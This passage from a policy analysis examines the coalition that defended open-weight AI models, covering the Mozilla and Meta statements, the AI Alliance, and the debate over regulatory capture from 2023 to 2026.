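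The signers conceded that malicious people can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them. Meta's statement has no such concession. Mozilla would probably have struggled to get Abeba Birhane's signature without one, given her research on abusive training data. The signers then answered that proprietary technologies have the same problems, which is true. But they did not discuss the senators' complaint that nobody can recall a released model like LLaMA, or the fact that users can remove its safeguards, and the word "weights" does not appear in their text.

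They also wrote that "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer". Access and scrutiny often go together, but the proposal by Seger and colleagues for vetted auditors shows that they don't have to. The sentence left open which of the two made technology safer, so a signer who wanted more audits and a signer who wanted free downloads could both agree with it.

The signers' harshest criticism was that it is "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that tight proprietary control is the only path to protecting society. Few people held that view, and even Seger and colleagues wanted to hold back only some highly capable models. Someone could agree with the criticism and still want the most capable models kept closed, so the sentence did not commit its signers to defending any particular release.

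Near the end of Mozilla's statement, the signers admitted that they had different views "on how open source AI should be managed and released", which was the question lawmakers had to answer. They also wrote that the debate about what "open" means should not slow anyone down. This allowed Meta's Yann LeCun to sign alongside Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative, which disputed Meta's use of the term. Because the signers had not fully agreed even on a conclusion, their statement fell short of what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people accept the same conclusion for different reasons.

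On regulation they warned that a rush towards "the wrong kind" could concentrate power and hurt competition, and left each reader to decide which kind was wrong. Several other phrases were just as easy to share:

| Phrase in the statement | Signers who could read it as their own | How it fitted what they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| "the wrong kind of regulation" | Andrew Ng; Mark Surman | For Ng, rules based on a model's size; for Surman, restrictive licences |
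| "current and future harms" | AI-ethics researchers such as Joy Buolamwini | Harm that AI already does comes first and counts as a safety problem |
| "independent research" | Academics | They need models that they could not afford to train |
| "public scrutiny and accountability" | Digital-rights advocates and Amba Kak of AI Now | Outsiders can check what large companies build |
| "barriers to entry" | Anjney Midha of a16z; Mistral's founders | Start-ups can compete without large compliance costs |
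| "concentrations of power" | Kak; LeCun | For Kak, the power of large technology companies, Meta included; for LeCun, the power of a few closed laboratories |
| "a spectrum of approaches" | Maffulli; LeCun | Strict open source counts, and so does Llama under Meta's licence |

Midha's firm opposed regulating model development, so it was probably least comfortable with the line about monitoring. But the signers wrote only of "helping regulators adopt tools", which did not commit them to letting regulators inspect anything.

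a16z could also speak its co-signers' language when the occasion called for it. Le quotes a statement to the Senate in which Andreessen wanted the future of AI to be shaped by "global voices, pooling together diverse insights and ethical frameworks". In his own statement to the Senate, Casado, a general partner at the firm, likewise praised a global community with a wide range of "insights and ethical frameworks", and called open-source AI a "democratizing force". The overlap suggests that the firm had prepared the passage for more than one occasion. It is hard to reconcile with the attack on "tech ethics" in Andreessen's manifesto, but it would have fitted easily into Mozilla's statement.

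### Biden's order divided the signers

The signers of Mozilla's statement split as soon as they had a policy to judge. Mensch and LeCun signed both the statement and the later letter against Biden's order. Ng, who also signed the statement, said he was "quite concerned" about the requirement to report models over a certain size, according to Le.

Surman took nearly the opposite view. In Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023), which appeared four days after the letter, he and another signer welcomed the order for reflecting ideas that researchers, foundations and activists had promoted for years. They praised its attention to present harms and its call for the Federal Trade Commission to promote competition. They also welcomed its instruction to the Commerce Department to collect views on the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights. They saw this as a way to reach a well-informed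 policy, and said the statement had been meant to encourage exactly this kind of approach. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had also signed the statement, was cautiously positive too. *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, which he wrote with Kapoor and Bommasani, summed up the order as "Good news on paper, but the devil is in the details".

These two camps may have been responding to different parts of the order. Mensch and Ng objected to duties that might one day fall on open developers, while Surman was pleased with the inquiry and the provisions on competition, and a person could hold both views. Still, although both groups had endorsed the same statement within the same week, one told the president that his order threatened open-source AI, and the other told the public that the order had made a promising start.

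Surman and his co-author wrote that nearly everyone agreed AI carries risks, and that a growing number thought regulation was part of the solution, but that people disagreed about what the regulation should look like. They also claimed less for openness than the statement had. Its last line calls openness "an antidote, not a poison", but a week later they described open source and open science as neither a silver bullet nor a danger, and added that open source could even help consolidate power "if it's not done right". LeCun might have been less willing to sign a text that included that warning.

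Mozilla's statement is therefore much better evidence that its signers shared an opponent than that they agreed on policy. Surman and his co-author described this opponent as people who used the fear of existential risk to propose approaches that would shut down open-source AI. They also valued having signers "from surprising places", and hoped that more of them would work on AI governance with people they usually disagreed with. In March 2024, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology drafted another joint letter, to the US commerce secretary, around three broad points of consensus, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Letter to U.S. Commerce Secretary Raimondo urging protection of openness and transparency*.

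### Two lists with two names in common

The groups shared a cause but did not necessarily work together, and a rough check is to compare their signature lists. Meta published 99 names. Mozilla's page shows 82 and links to the full list, which had 1,821 signatures in a later copy. Of the 179 different people among Meta's 99 and Mozilla's 82, only two appear in both groups. They are John Borthwick, who runs the investment firm Betaworks, and Julien Chaumond, the chief technology officer of Hugging Face.

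The overlap grows when employers are counted. Eight organisations have somebody on each list: a16z, Hugging Face, Betaworks, the University of California at Berkeley, MIT, Harvard, and in France the research institute Inria and the École normale supérieure. But most of these links mean little, because five of the eight are universities or research institutes, where the signatories may never have met. Betaworks is on both lists only because Borthwick signed twice. This leaves Hugging Face and a16z as the organisations most likely to have connected the two efforts. Hugging Face had Chaumond on both lists and Yacine Jernite on Mozilla's. Seven people from a16z, including both founders, are on Meta's list, but only Midha is among Mozilla's 82 signatories.

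Meta was also a link between the statements. LeCun and Joelle Pineau signed Mozilla's statement as Meta employees. No current Meta employee signed the company's own statement, presumably because Meta wanted endorsements from outsiders.

The 82 names are less than 5% of Mozilla's signers, and Mozilla probably put well-known people near the top. Some of Meta's other supporters may appear further down, so the overlap is at least two. Signing also depends on who gets an invitation, so Andreessen's absence from the first 82 names doesn't mean that he read the statement and refused to sign.

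Even so, the two lists came from different circles. Nineteen of Meta's 99 supporters worked at venture firms or start-up investors such as a16z, Y Combinator and Lux Capital, compared with about five of Mozilla's 82. Nvidia, Intel, AMD and Qualcomm each had an executive on Meta's list, while no chipmaker appeared on Mozilla's. Eight of Mozilla's signatories came from its own staff, fellowship and venture fund. Its list also included the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa and two serving ministers, Jean-Noël Barrot of France and Audrey Tang of Taiwan. The ministers could more easily sign a text that proposed no rule than one that took a side on legislation.

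Meta's statement drew signatories from some groups that were missing among the first signatories of Mozilla's. They included professors from Kinshasa, Pretoria and Montevideo, and several digital rights advocates in Africa, such as Teki Akuetteh of the Africa Digital Rights Hub and Wairagala Wakabi of CIPESA, which works on internet policy. But none of the American critics of large technology companies who signed Mozilla's general defense of openness, such as Kak and Buolamwini, had signed Meta's statement, which thanked the company for Llama.

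The letter to Biden drew signers from both circles, or at least from their business side. Masad and Lütke had signed Meta's statement, and Mensch had signed Mozilla's. All three ran technology companies, and Le's description of the other signers includes no civil rights or privacy campaigners. Founders, investors and LeCun seem to have been the most likely to sign more than one of the texts.

### The founding of the AI Alliance

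On 5 December 2023, Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance to support "open innovation and open science in AI". Joining it nominally involved more than signing a statement. The launch announcement lists 57 organisations, including the two founders. Eighteen are universities, among them Cornell, Yale, Imperial College London and the University of Tokyo. About 25 are companies, including Sony, Oracle and start-ups such as LangChain and LlamaIndex, which make tools for building on language models. The rest include the physics laboratory CERN, the Cleveland Clinic, the Linux Foundation, and two US government agencies, NASA and the National Science Foundation (NSF).

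The Alliance set itself six broad aims:

- to develop benchmarks and evaluation tools, including a catalogue of vetted tools for safety and security
- to advance open foundation models, especially multilingual and scientific ones
- to promote the software that AI chips depend on
- to support teaching and exploratory research
- to inform the public and policymakers about benefits, risks and "precision regulation"
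- to run initiatives and events that encourage open development

"Precision regulation" is IBM's term for regulating particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Ng favoured roughly that approach, while Surman had warned senators against it. The phrase is a small part of the announcement, but it is more specific about regulation than anything in Mozilla's statement.

Some of the other aims match particular members' interests. AMD, Intel and Cerebras compete with Nvidia, the market leader in AI chips. Developers have written much of the existing AI software for Nvidia's chips, so better software for other chips would help all three companies. An Nvidia executive had signed Meta's statement in July, but Nvidia was not among the Alliance's 57 members.

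Other members gave their own reasons for joining. The Mass Open Cloud Alliance, a computing project run by Boston University and Harvard, hoped that members would use its cloud. The Indian Institute of Technology Bombay wanted language models for more languages, accents and dialects. Aitomatic, which makes AI for industry, talked about companies' independence. A Singaporean research institute looked forward to "well-regulated AI models", while the insurance technology company Roadzen welcomed the contrast with AI "tightly controlled by a few entities". Members could find their own concerns in the Alliance's list of projects, as Mozilla's signers had in a single text, but a university could work on benchmarks without having any opinion on open weights.

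Joining the AI Alliance did not mean that an institution supported everything Meta wanted. Members included Stability AI, whose chief executive, Emad Mostaque, had signed the extinction statement, and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose founders included Google and Microsoft. The Partnership's chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, said that open science and innovation should contribute to safe and responsible AI, a view that a supporter of closed models could also express.

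The two government agencies are an even weaker sign of political agreement. They belonged to the same federal government that had just ordered an inquiry into the risks and benefits of open weights. The NSF said it planned to offer the Alliance's tools to American researchers through a pilot programme it was setting up to give them access to computing power, data and models. NASA was more enthusiastic, calling open innovation "all but essential" to fair access and collaboration.

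### Who stayed outside

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft were not members of the AI Alliance. Meta had no general objection to working with them, since in July it had joined all four, along with Amazon and Inflection, in making voluntary safety commitments at the White House. According to Le, these involved public reports on their models, outside testing, research on societal risks and investment in cybersecurity. But an alliance for open innovation had less to offer companies that sold access to closed models. Without them, it looked like a group of organizations that were not leading the field, and some members encouraged that impression. The president of ServiceNow, a business software company, said there was "no room for a winner-take-all approach".

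Many defenders of open models were also missing from the Alliance, including Mistral, EleutherAI, Mozilla, the Open Source Initiative and a16z, and it had no digital-rights group. Its membership overlapped more with Meta's list of supporters than with Mozilla's list of 82 names. Nine of the 57 members had somebody on Meta's list: IBM, AMD, Intel, Hugging Face, Together AI, Berkeley, the University of Texas at Austin, the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. Only five had somebody on Mozilla's: Hugging Face, Berkeley, Cornell, the Linux Foundation and Meta itself.

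The announcement contains no criticism of closed laboratories, and its wording would have allowed them to join. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, said that Meta thought AI was better when developed openly, but added that the Alliance's shared tools and knowledge could help everyone make progress "whether models are shared openly or not". The announcement does not require members to release weights, code or data. Such a requirement would have been awkward for several members, because a hospital or a physics laboratory may have no large model to release, and a company that publishes one model may want to sell the next. It might also have bound Meta, which had good commercial reasons not to commit itself.

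This made the Alliance easy to join, so membership was a poor measure of commitment to openness. A company could help build a safety benchmark, keep its own models private and still be a member. Some of that work, such as tests of whether a model gives dangerous answers, is useful for both open and closed models, so Clegg's wording had some substance. But membership alone doesn't show that all 57 members opposed restricting open weights.

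### From working groups to lobbying

The founders planned to start with member-run working groups, at least one for each main topic. They also promised a governing board and a technical oversight committee, which would set standards and guidelines for projects. None of these bodies existed at the launch, and the announcement leaves open how many seats IBM and Meta would have, how members would vote, and whether anyone needed the members' consent to speak for them. Jim Zemlin, who ran the Linux Foundation, offered the foundation as a "neutral home" for essential parts of the work. That would have reassured members who did not want two large companies to own their shared work.

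Who could speak for the members became important in 2024, when the Alliance opposed California's safety bill, SB 1047. The Alliance had invited universities and science agencies to work on tools and research, and many members had joined for reasons unrelated to the bill. Its opposition is therefore better evidence of what its leadership wanted than of what all the members thought.

The joint letter remained in use after the Alliance was formed. In July 2026, technology companies again defended open weights together in NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which urges policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

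## The charge of regulatory capture

Defenders of open models disagreed about which regulation would be good, but many agreed on how it could go wrong. They said the few companies with the strongest closed models were spreading fear of AI, and that frightened governments would respond with rules that smaller or more open competitors could not meet. They called this regulatory capture, a term economists had long used about industries such as airlines and trucking.

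### Stigler, Yandle and a two-part test

In his classic 1971 model of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued that companies often want regulation, contrary to the common assumption that governments regulate an industry to protect the public from it. A government has powers that no company has, and can fix prices, pay subsidies and keep new competitors out of the market. A few established companies share the gains, so each has good reason to pay for lobbying. The public may lose more in total, but each person loses only a few dollars, and hardly anyone will campaign over that.

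Suppose a licence to train AI models costs $5 million a year in lawyers, tests and paperwork. A company with annual revenue of $2 billion spends 0.25% of that revenue on the licence, while a start-up with revenue of $5 million spends all of it. The large company complains about the paperwork but gains more than it spends if the licence removes even one serious competitor.

Stigler also thought that an industry would want the government to suppress substitutes for its product, as butter producers would with margarine. Open-weight models are a substitute for closed ones, and a licensing requirement could harm their developers beyond the cost of the paperwork. If a licence required developers to monitor their users or withdraw faulty models, nobody who released weights could comply, whatever their resources.

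In 1983 Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained how such rules win public support. His example was the American laws that banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, welcomed them because they made more money when the legal shops closed. The two groups never had to meet, and the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws. This doesn't settle whether the laws were good, since they may also have reduced drunkenness.

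People who write about AI have mostly used "capture" in Stigler's sense, but social scientists have widened the term since Stigler. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. By this test, a company has not captured anything if it lobbies successfully for a rule that benefits the public, or if it profits from a bad rule that officials thought of by themselves. The test applies equally to rules that are too weak and rules that are too strict.

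The United States had no AI licensing law in 2023, so no such law could yet meet the first part of the test. Defenders of open models were accusing the closed laboratories of attempting capture and predicting that the attempt would succeed.

### The charge as its authors made it

Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* on 6 June 2023, the day the two senators wrote to Meta about the LLaMA leak. Shin (2023) reports that he wrote it because what he called a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington. Using Yandle's model, he called the people who sincerely feared AI the Baptists. The bootleggers, he wrote, were executives who "stand to make more money" from a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected against start-ups and open source (Fudzilla, 2023). He predicted that the bootleggers would get what they want because they are "cynical operators" and the Baptists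 are "naive ideologues" (SiliconANGLE, *Actually, AI will save the world, not destroy it*, 2023).

Andreessen changed Yandle's model, in which the Baptists believe in their cause, by arguing that some experts on AI risk are paid to be pessimists. According to the highlights in buchman.co.il's *Why AI will save the world*, he still wanted the large laboratories to build AI as fast as they could, so long as the government did not protect them from competitors.

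At the end of October, just before the British summit on AI safety, Yann LeCun wrote on X that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei were the ones lobbying on a massive scale and trying to capture the regulation of AI. He was arguing with Max Tegmark, a physicist who had campaigned for a pause in AI development. LeCun said that Tegmark, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were giving the three executives ammunition, and that success would leave a small number of companies in control of AI. Bloomberg reported on 1 November that Hassabis had called Meta's criticism preposterous.

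Andrew Ng went further than LeCun the same week, telling the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were creating fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. He said lobbyists used that fear to argue for damaging laws. LeCun had accused the companies of exploiting a fear that Hinton and Bengio really felt, not of creating it.

In February 2024 Ben Horowitz made the charge of regulatory capture against President Biden's executive order. Unlike the others who made the charge, he was criticizing a policy already in force, though its reporting requirement applied only to training runs far larger than LLaMA's.

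That month, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2024) also raised the charge in a report, calling the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing". It drew on sources who agreed about little else. The committee quoted a16z on the danger of a "government-protected cartel" that relied on speculative claims about AI risk. In the same paragraph, it quoted the Open Markets Institute, which wanted much tougher antitrust policy than a16z did, on companies that distract policymakers with "far-off, improbable risks". A third warning came from Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who holds a chair named after DeepMind.

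The committee described a less deliberate form of capture, in which officials who knew little about AI might come to rely on a small group of industry experts, or everyone involved might settle into one way of thinking. It also noted that both sides now had their own forums, listing the AI Alliance alongside the Frontier Model Forum, led by Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. It advised the government to favour neither open nor closed models. One investor who had given evidence summarised the report in Air Street Press' *AI and the Future of Britain* as a call to reject both "safety panic" and capture, but the committee had also written that releasing models without guardrails might pose credible risks. According to Computer Weekly, the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, later complained that the government was doing too little to guard against capture.

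### Whether licensing would have paid

The charge combined three claims: that laboratories with closed models would profit from licensing, that they lobbied for it, and that they did not believe their own warnings about catastrophe. Each could be true without the others, and the evidence for them differs greatly.

The claim about profit is plausible, but it depends on the licence. Two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that companies would gain much. One said AI developers had not yet turned their products into successful businesses, so were not trying to protect those products through regulation. Another said regulatory barriers to entry do not matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", presumably because anyone who can pay for the training can also pay for the licence.

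The second argument holds for companies that train the largest models, but OpenAI had other competitors. A start-up could download Llama 2 without paying for any training. If a licensing requirement had stopped Meta from releasing the weights, the start-up would have had to rent a model, quite possibly from OpenAI, even though the requirement never applied to the start-up. Closed laboratories therefore stood to gain much more from conditions that open release cannot meet than from paperwork that every large company can afford.

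Licensing also carried risks for the companies with the strongest models. An agency that could refuse or withdraw a licence could delay those models, and it would probably examine them first. A test of dangerous abilities that applied only to the most capable models would have delayed OpenAI without affecting most developers of open models.

### What the laboratories asked for

The best evidence that a closed laboratory wanted licensing is Altman's own Senate testimony. On 16 May 2023 Altman, whose company had the best-known AI product in the world, told a subcommittee that he would create a new agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence of anyone who broke its safety standards. He also proposed tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself, and audits by independent experts.

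But Altman told the same hearing that new laws should not hold back smaller companies, researchers or open-source models. Six days later, he and two OpenAI colleagues wrote that companies and open-source projects should be able to develop models below a significant capability threshold without licences or audits. They were asking for regulation of future models, mainly those of OpenAI and its closest competitors. A critic could reasonably answer that the threshold could be lowered, or that open models would reach it within a few years, and that the exemption would then no longer protect them.

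The other two witnesses also complicate the view of the hearing as a contest between incumbents and newcomers. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of OpenAI, supported a new agency but warned that heavy rules could keep out small companies. Christina Montgomery of IBM, a far larger company than OpenAI, opposed creating one. Seven months after the hearing, IBM founded the AI Alliance with Meta.

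OpenAI's lobbying in Europe is hard to reconcile with the charge that it wanted heavy regulation to keep out competitors, since the AI Act was an opportunity to get it. In June 2023 the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that the company had lobbied officials to soften the Act. In a 2022 paper it sent them, OpenAI had argued that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, which would have spared it the strictest duties. Wei and colleagues cite this reporting when they observe that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private.

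A company may lobby both for and against regulation because it wants strict rules where they cost its rivals more than itself and light rules everywhere else. One interviewee, a former congressional staffer, thought that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that they spend nothing extra while their competitors have to catch up. This seems a fair reading of some industry proposals. But attributing both kinds of lobbying to the same motive requires evidence about the particular rules, and LeCun offered none with his accusation. He also accused Hassabis and Amodei, which went beyond the evidence about Altman.

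### Whether the fear was sincere

The claim of insincerity is the weakest. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He had no laboratory to protect then, since he helped found OpenAI ten months later. He may have come to find the belief convenient, but he had stated it years before Llama was released.

Many people who shared this fear did not run AI companies. Bengio was a university professor in Montreal. Hinton left Google in May 2023, saying that he wanted to speak freely about the dangers. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, was a non-profit. Andreessen replied that some of these people are paid to worry, but so is anyone with a salary for studying a risk, including epidemiologists and fire inspectors. Funding can influence what researchers study and how strongly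 they warn about it, but that is a much weaker claim than saying they are lying.

David Sacks, who later became one of the charge's most prominent supporters, was more careful at first. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him calling loss of control and widespread job loss "legitimate things to worry about" in May 2025, while saying that Anthropic exaggerated them. It is easier to believe that Anthropic exaggerated these risks than that it invented them, but exaggeration reveals little about its motives, because people who are sincerely afraid also exaggerate.

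The head of a closed laboratory may sincerely believe that open release is dangerous and also know that restricting it would be good for business. In Yandle's terms, he would be both a Baptist and a bootlegger, and he may not know which reason matters more to him.

### What a motive can tell a policymaker

Even if the laboratories' motives were wholly selfish, their arguments could still be right. A company that sells fire doors profits when the council requires them, but the doors may still be needed. Anyone with a model's weights can test whether fine-tuning removes its refusals, and the result does not depend on whether OpenAI, Meta or a university runs the test.

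A speaker's motives matter more when nobody can check the claim. In 2023 only the laboratories knew what their unreleased models could do, so policymakers had to decide how far to trust the laboratories' descriptions. Suppose a company would issue a warning nine times out of ten whether or not its next model was dangerous, because warnings are good for business. A listener would then learn nothing about the danger from its warning. Suppose an independent scientist would issue a warning six times out of ten if the danger were real and two times out of ten if it were not. The scientist's warning would triple the odds of danger. A motive can therefore make a company's warning worthless as evidence, but it can't make the warning evidence that the model is safe.

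Meta had a commercial reason to say that openness makes models safer, and a16z had one to say that extinction was a fantasy. A policymaker who discounts Altman's warnings because of his own interests should discount these reassurances too, and look for people who argue against their own interests or have little at stake.

Considering a company's motives can also help officials examine the details of a rule it proposes. They can ask whether a different rule would reduce the same danger with less harm to the company's competitors. For example, requiring developers to test models for dangerous abilities before release might address much of the concern about biological weapons without requiring them to monitor users afterwards. If the company insists on a version that excludes open release, it should have to explain why. The House of Lords committee recommended something similar when it suggested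 measuring how new policies and standards affect competition and having outsiders challenge them before they take effect.

### What policy experts thought

Wei and colleagues studied how industry influence worked in practice. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, mostly with people in the United States. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and staff of think tanks and advocacy groups. None then worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI. All spoke anonymously, because most information about lobbying is private and people who rely on access to officials rarely discuss it under their own names.

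The researchers first asked interviewees what AI regulation should achieve and what the companies wanted. They then showed them a table of ways to influence policy and asked which ones mattered. Agenda-setting (affecting which problems and solutions officials consider) came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13 and influence over academic research in 10. The table may have encouraged interviewees to agree with items on it, and the sample was small and not random, so these numbers show what well-placed observers worried about, not how much influence the companies had.

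Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, although many were uneasy about how much influence industry had. Most worried that capture would lead to rules that were too weak, or to none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against their competitors, as Andreessen and LeCun had accused the laboratories of doing. One congressional interviewee thought that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI.

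Their disagreement about the purpose of regulation may matter even more. Interviewees named 14 different public-interest goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews, but there was much less agreement on the rest. Without some agreement on the public interest, nobody can say whether a policy goes against it. a16z could call a licensing law capture because it would slow start-ups, while the Open Markets Institute could use the word for an AI industry that the government had failed to restrain. The word "capture" therefore united defenders of open models much as the phrases in Mozilla's statement did, by letting people with opposite complaints use the same language.

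Wei and colleagues also doubted the sincerity of some corporate accusers, whose charges of capture "seem to serve their own interests". Their examples include Andreessen, his firm, LeCun and Clément Delangue, who ran Hugging Face, as well as the Senate hearing where Altman testified. They warned that such accusations can be premature, when lawmakers are still debating the rules, or harmful. They cited a study of Boston, where talk of regulatory capture had helped to legitimise deregulating taxis and similar services.

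### The mirror charge against Meta and the investors

Critics of the open-model coalition made the same charge against it. If weak rules can count as capture, Meta and a16z might be pursuing it by persuading governments to leave open models alone. Some of the experts' examples fit this argument. One expert mentioned industry's efforts to have the EU define its open-source AI exemption broadly. Another described companies opposing regulation of open models on the grounds that open source was "an engine of economic growth". A third said that when a16z announced in 2023 that it would fund politicians who shared its views, many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

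Andreessen had a financial interest of his own. TIME reported that his firm had backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023. Disconnect, a blog critical of the technology industry, pointed out that the firm had been one of the biggest promoters of crypto and suggested that AI was simply the next thing it was promoting. Andreessen had made the same kind of argument about the laboratories, and this one has the same weakness. His stake in AI start-ups is a reason to check his claims, but they may still be true.

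The investors replied, in line with a16z's Little Tech Agenda, that they were asking for less government, not for a favour from it. Andreessen had also said that the large laboratories should be free to build as fast as they liked, which suggests that he was not trying to use the law against them. Meta could add that openness was good for safety and that everyone, including its competitors, could download Llama.

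The reply works against Stigler's version of the charge, because a market without licences doesn't keep anyone out. It is much weaker against the broader version, in which the public loses. A chemical company that persuades a government not to regulate its waste doesn't shut out any competitors, but it can still harm people who drink the water downstream. An exemption for open models alone would also give them an advantage over closed ones, so the companies that lobby for it can't claim to want nothing from the government. Whether such an exemption harms the public depends on how much danger open models add, which neither side could settle by pointing to the other's investments.

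*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, developed the opposite charge into a systematic study. It described arguments that many investors and companies had used against regulation as narratives that justify capture. Abeba Birhane had signed Mozilla's statement in 2023, alongside LeCun and a partner at a16z.

The team listed 27 mechanisms that can enable capture, including lobbying, private meetings, jobs for former officials, sponsored research and disregard for existing laws. Two researchers read each of 100 news articles and marked every mechanism they found, for a total of 249 instances. The team collected 25 of the articles itself and took the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits and the EU's negotiations over the AI Act. Forty-nine articles also contained arguments that served to justify capture. The most common was that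 regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15.

Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture there was or whether it affected any policy. In the terms of Wei and colleagues' test, the 249 instances they counted are possible means of influence, not harmful outcomes. The categories were also hard to apply. Working separately, the two readers chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, and they settled the differences by discussion.

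The researchers sorted the arguments they found into 11 groups, nearly all of them reasons to regulate less, later or through voluntary pledges. None was a claim that AI is so dangerous that only a few companies should build it. This is some evidence against the idea that the industry's main strategy was to frighten governments into strict regulation. The evidence is weaker because the researchers based their list partly on the tobacco, oil and drug industries, where companies are best known for resisting regulation. A team that starts from those cases may be less likely to notice a company that wants more regulation.

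According to Birhane and colleagues, by 2025 a16z and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, were backing the same political fund to promote policies that favoured the industry. OpenAI was one of the companies that a16z had accused of seeking regulatory capture.

### The charge returns in 2026

Sacks, a venture investor who had become President Trump's AI adviser, revived the charge in October 2025. He accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to an admiring article in Freedom Bunker. The charge became urgent in July 2026, when the White House accused a Chinese start-up of stealing abilities from an American laboratory and restrictions on open weights looked more likely. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both were warning Washington about powerful open-weight models. Sacks and other critics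 replied that more scrutiny of these models could entrench the largest companies.

His argument had become more concrete than in 2023, because he could now name companies that a restriction would hurt. ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports that he said on a podcast that American companies were already building on Chinese weights. He named two AI start-ups, Thinking Machines and Cursor, which had both started from Kimi K2.5. If the government treated such models as stolen goods, he said, it would put "a dagger through the heart" of American open source.

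Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", according to AI Central's *Cui Bono*. He asked for tighter controls on chip exports, action against companies that train on the outputs of other companies' models at industrial scale, and mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. AI Central observed that these proposals matched Anthropic's commercial interests. Its opponents' positions also matched their own commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model and Palantir was selling custom open-weight models to the government.

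Masnick (2026) was not persuaded by Amodei's denial and wrote in his headline that Anthropic wanted to ban everything that made open models good. His complaint resembles the earlier one about licences. A test that applies to every model can still be harder for open ones to pass if developers have to show that nobody will be able to remove the safeguards later. If a test measured only what a model can do before its release, open and closed developers would face much the same task.

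The list of accused companies had also changed. In 2023 Microsoft and Google had told the House of Lords that powerful open models needed more guardrails. In July 2026 Microsoft helped to lead the open letter in defence of open weights, and Google and OpenAI signed it a few days after its release. Masnick suggests that they joined because their absence was drawing attention, so they may have signed more out of embarrassment than conviction. Anthropic was left as the main target, with far fewer companies accused alongside it than when LeCun made the charge.

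The claim that closed laboratories wanted regulation had much better support by then. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes written proposals from Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, all of whom wanted outsiders to examine the most advanced models before release. Amodei wanted a federal agency that would have the power, from its first day, to block a release. Hassabis preferred an industry-funded body overseen by the government, and Altman preferred an international forum led by the United States. Axios noted that their companies already had the lawyers and security staff for a complicated approval process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find such a process much harder.

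In August, Sacks compared these ideas to the office where Americans queue for a driving licence. He predicted long delays, victory for China and "pure regulatory capture". The delays are a serious objection to a federal agency, but not obviously a sign of capture. The companies with the most advanced models would be first in the queue, so a slow agency would help them only if it delayed their competitors even more.

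In September, after Amodei called for the leading laboratories to "pace the frontier" and Altman agreed, Sacks told the laboratories to slow down, since they were the frontier and needed nobody's permission. If they refused without the regulation they wanted, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post.

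A laboratory could fail this test and still be sincere. Anthropic might believe that everyone should slow down, but that it would lose its lead to a less careful company if it slowed down alone, and so ask for a rule that applied to all. Passing would be weak evidence of sincerity, because Sacks had already given a selfish reason for slowing down. The companies could face enormous legal claims if one of their models carried out a damaging cyberattack, and customers preferred AI that behaved predictably.

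## The evidence on risk that the coalition cited

Whether closed laboratories acted out of self-interest was a separate question from how dangerous open models were. On the danger, defenders of open models made four kinds of factual claim: that openness makes AI more secure, as it had done for software; that current models add little to existing risks; that the danger of extinction is speculation; and that restricting open models would concentrate power. These claims are independent of one another, and few coalition members relied on all four.

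| Claim | Who relied on it most | Best support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness improves security, as with software | Meta, a16z, open-source organisations | Outsiders who have the weights can test a model more thoroughly | Nobody can read weights the way programmers read code |
| Current models add little risk | Academics, digital-rights groups, free-market think tanks | Closed models and web search often give the same help | Does not hold for sexual images of real people, and says little about later models |
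| Existential risk is speculative | a16z, Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng | No AI system has caused a catastrophe on that scale | A catastrophe that can happen only once leaves no earlier cases to study |
| Restriction concentrates power | Nearly every group | Few organisations can afford to train large models | Open weights do little about control of chips and computing power |

### The analogy with software security

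Martin Casado told senators that open source works like peer review, because thousands or even millions of people examine each line and find flaws that could stay hidden for a long time in a proprietary product (*Written Statement of Martin Casado*, 2023). Meta had said much the same about Llama 2.

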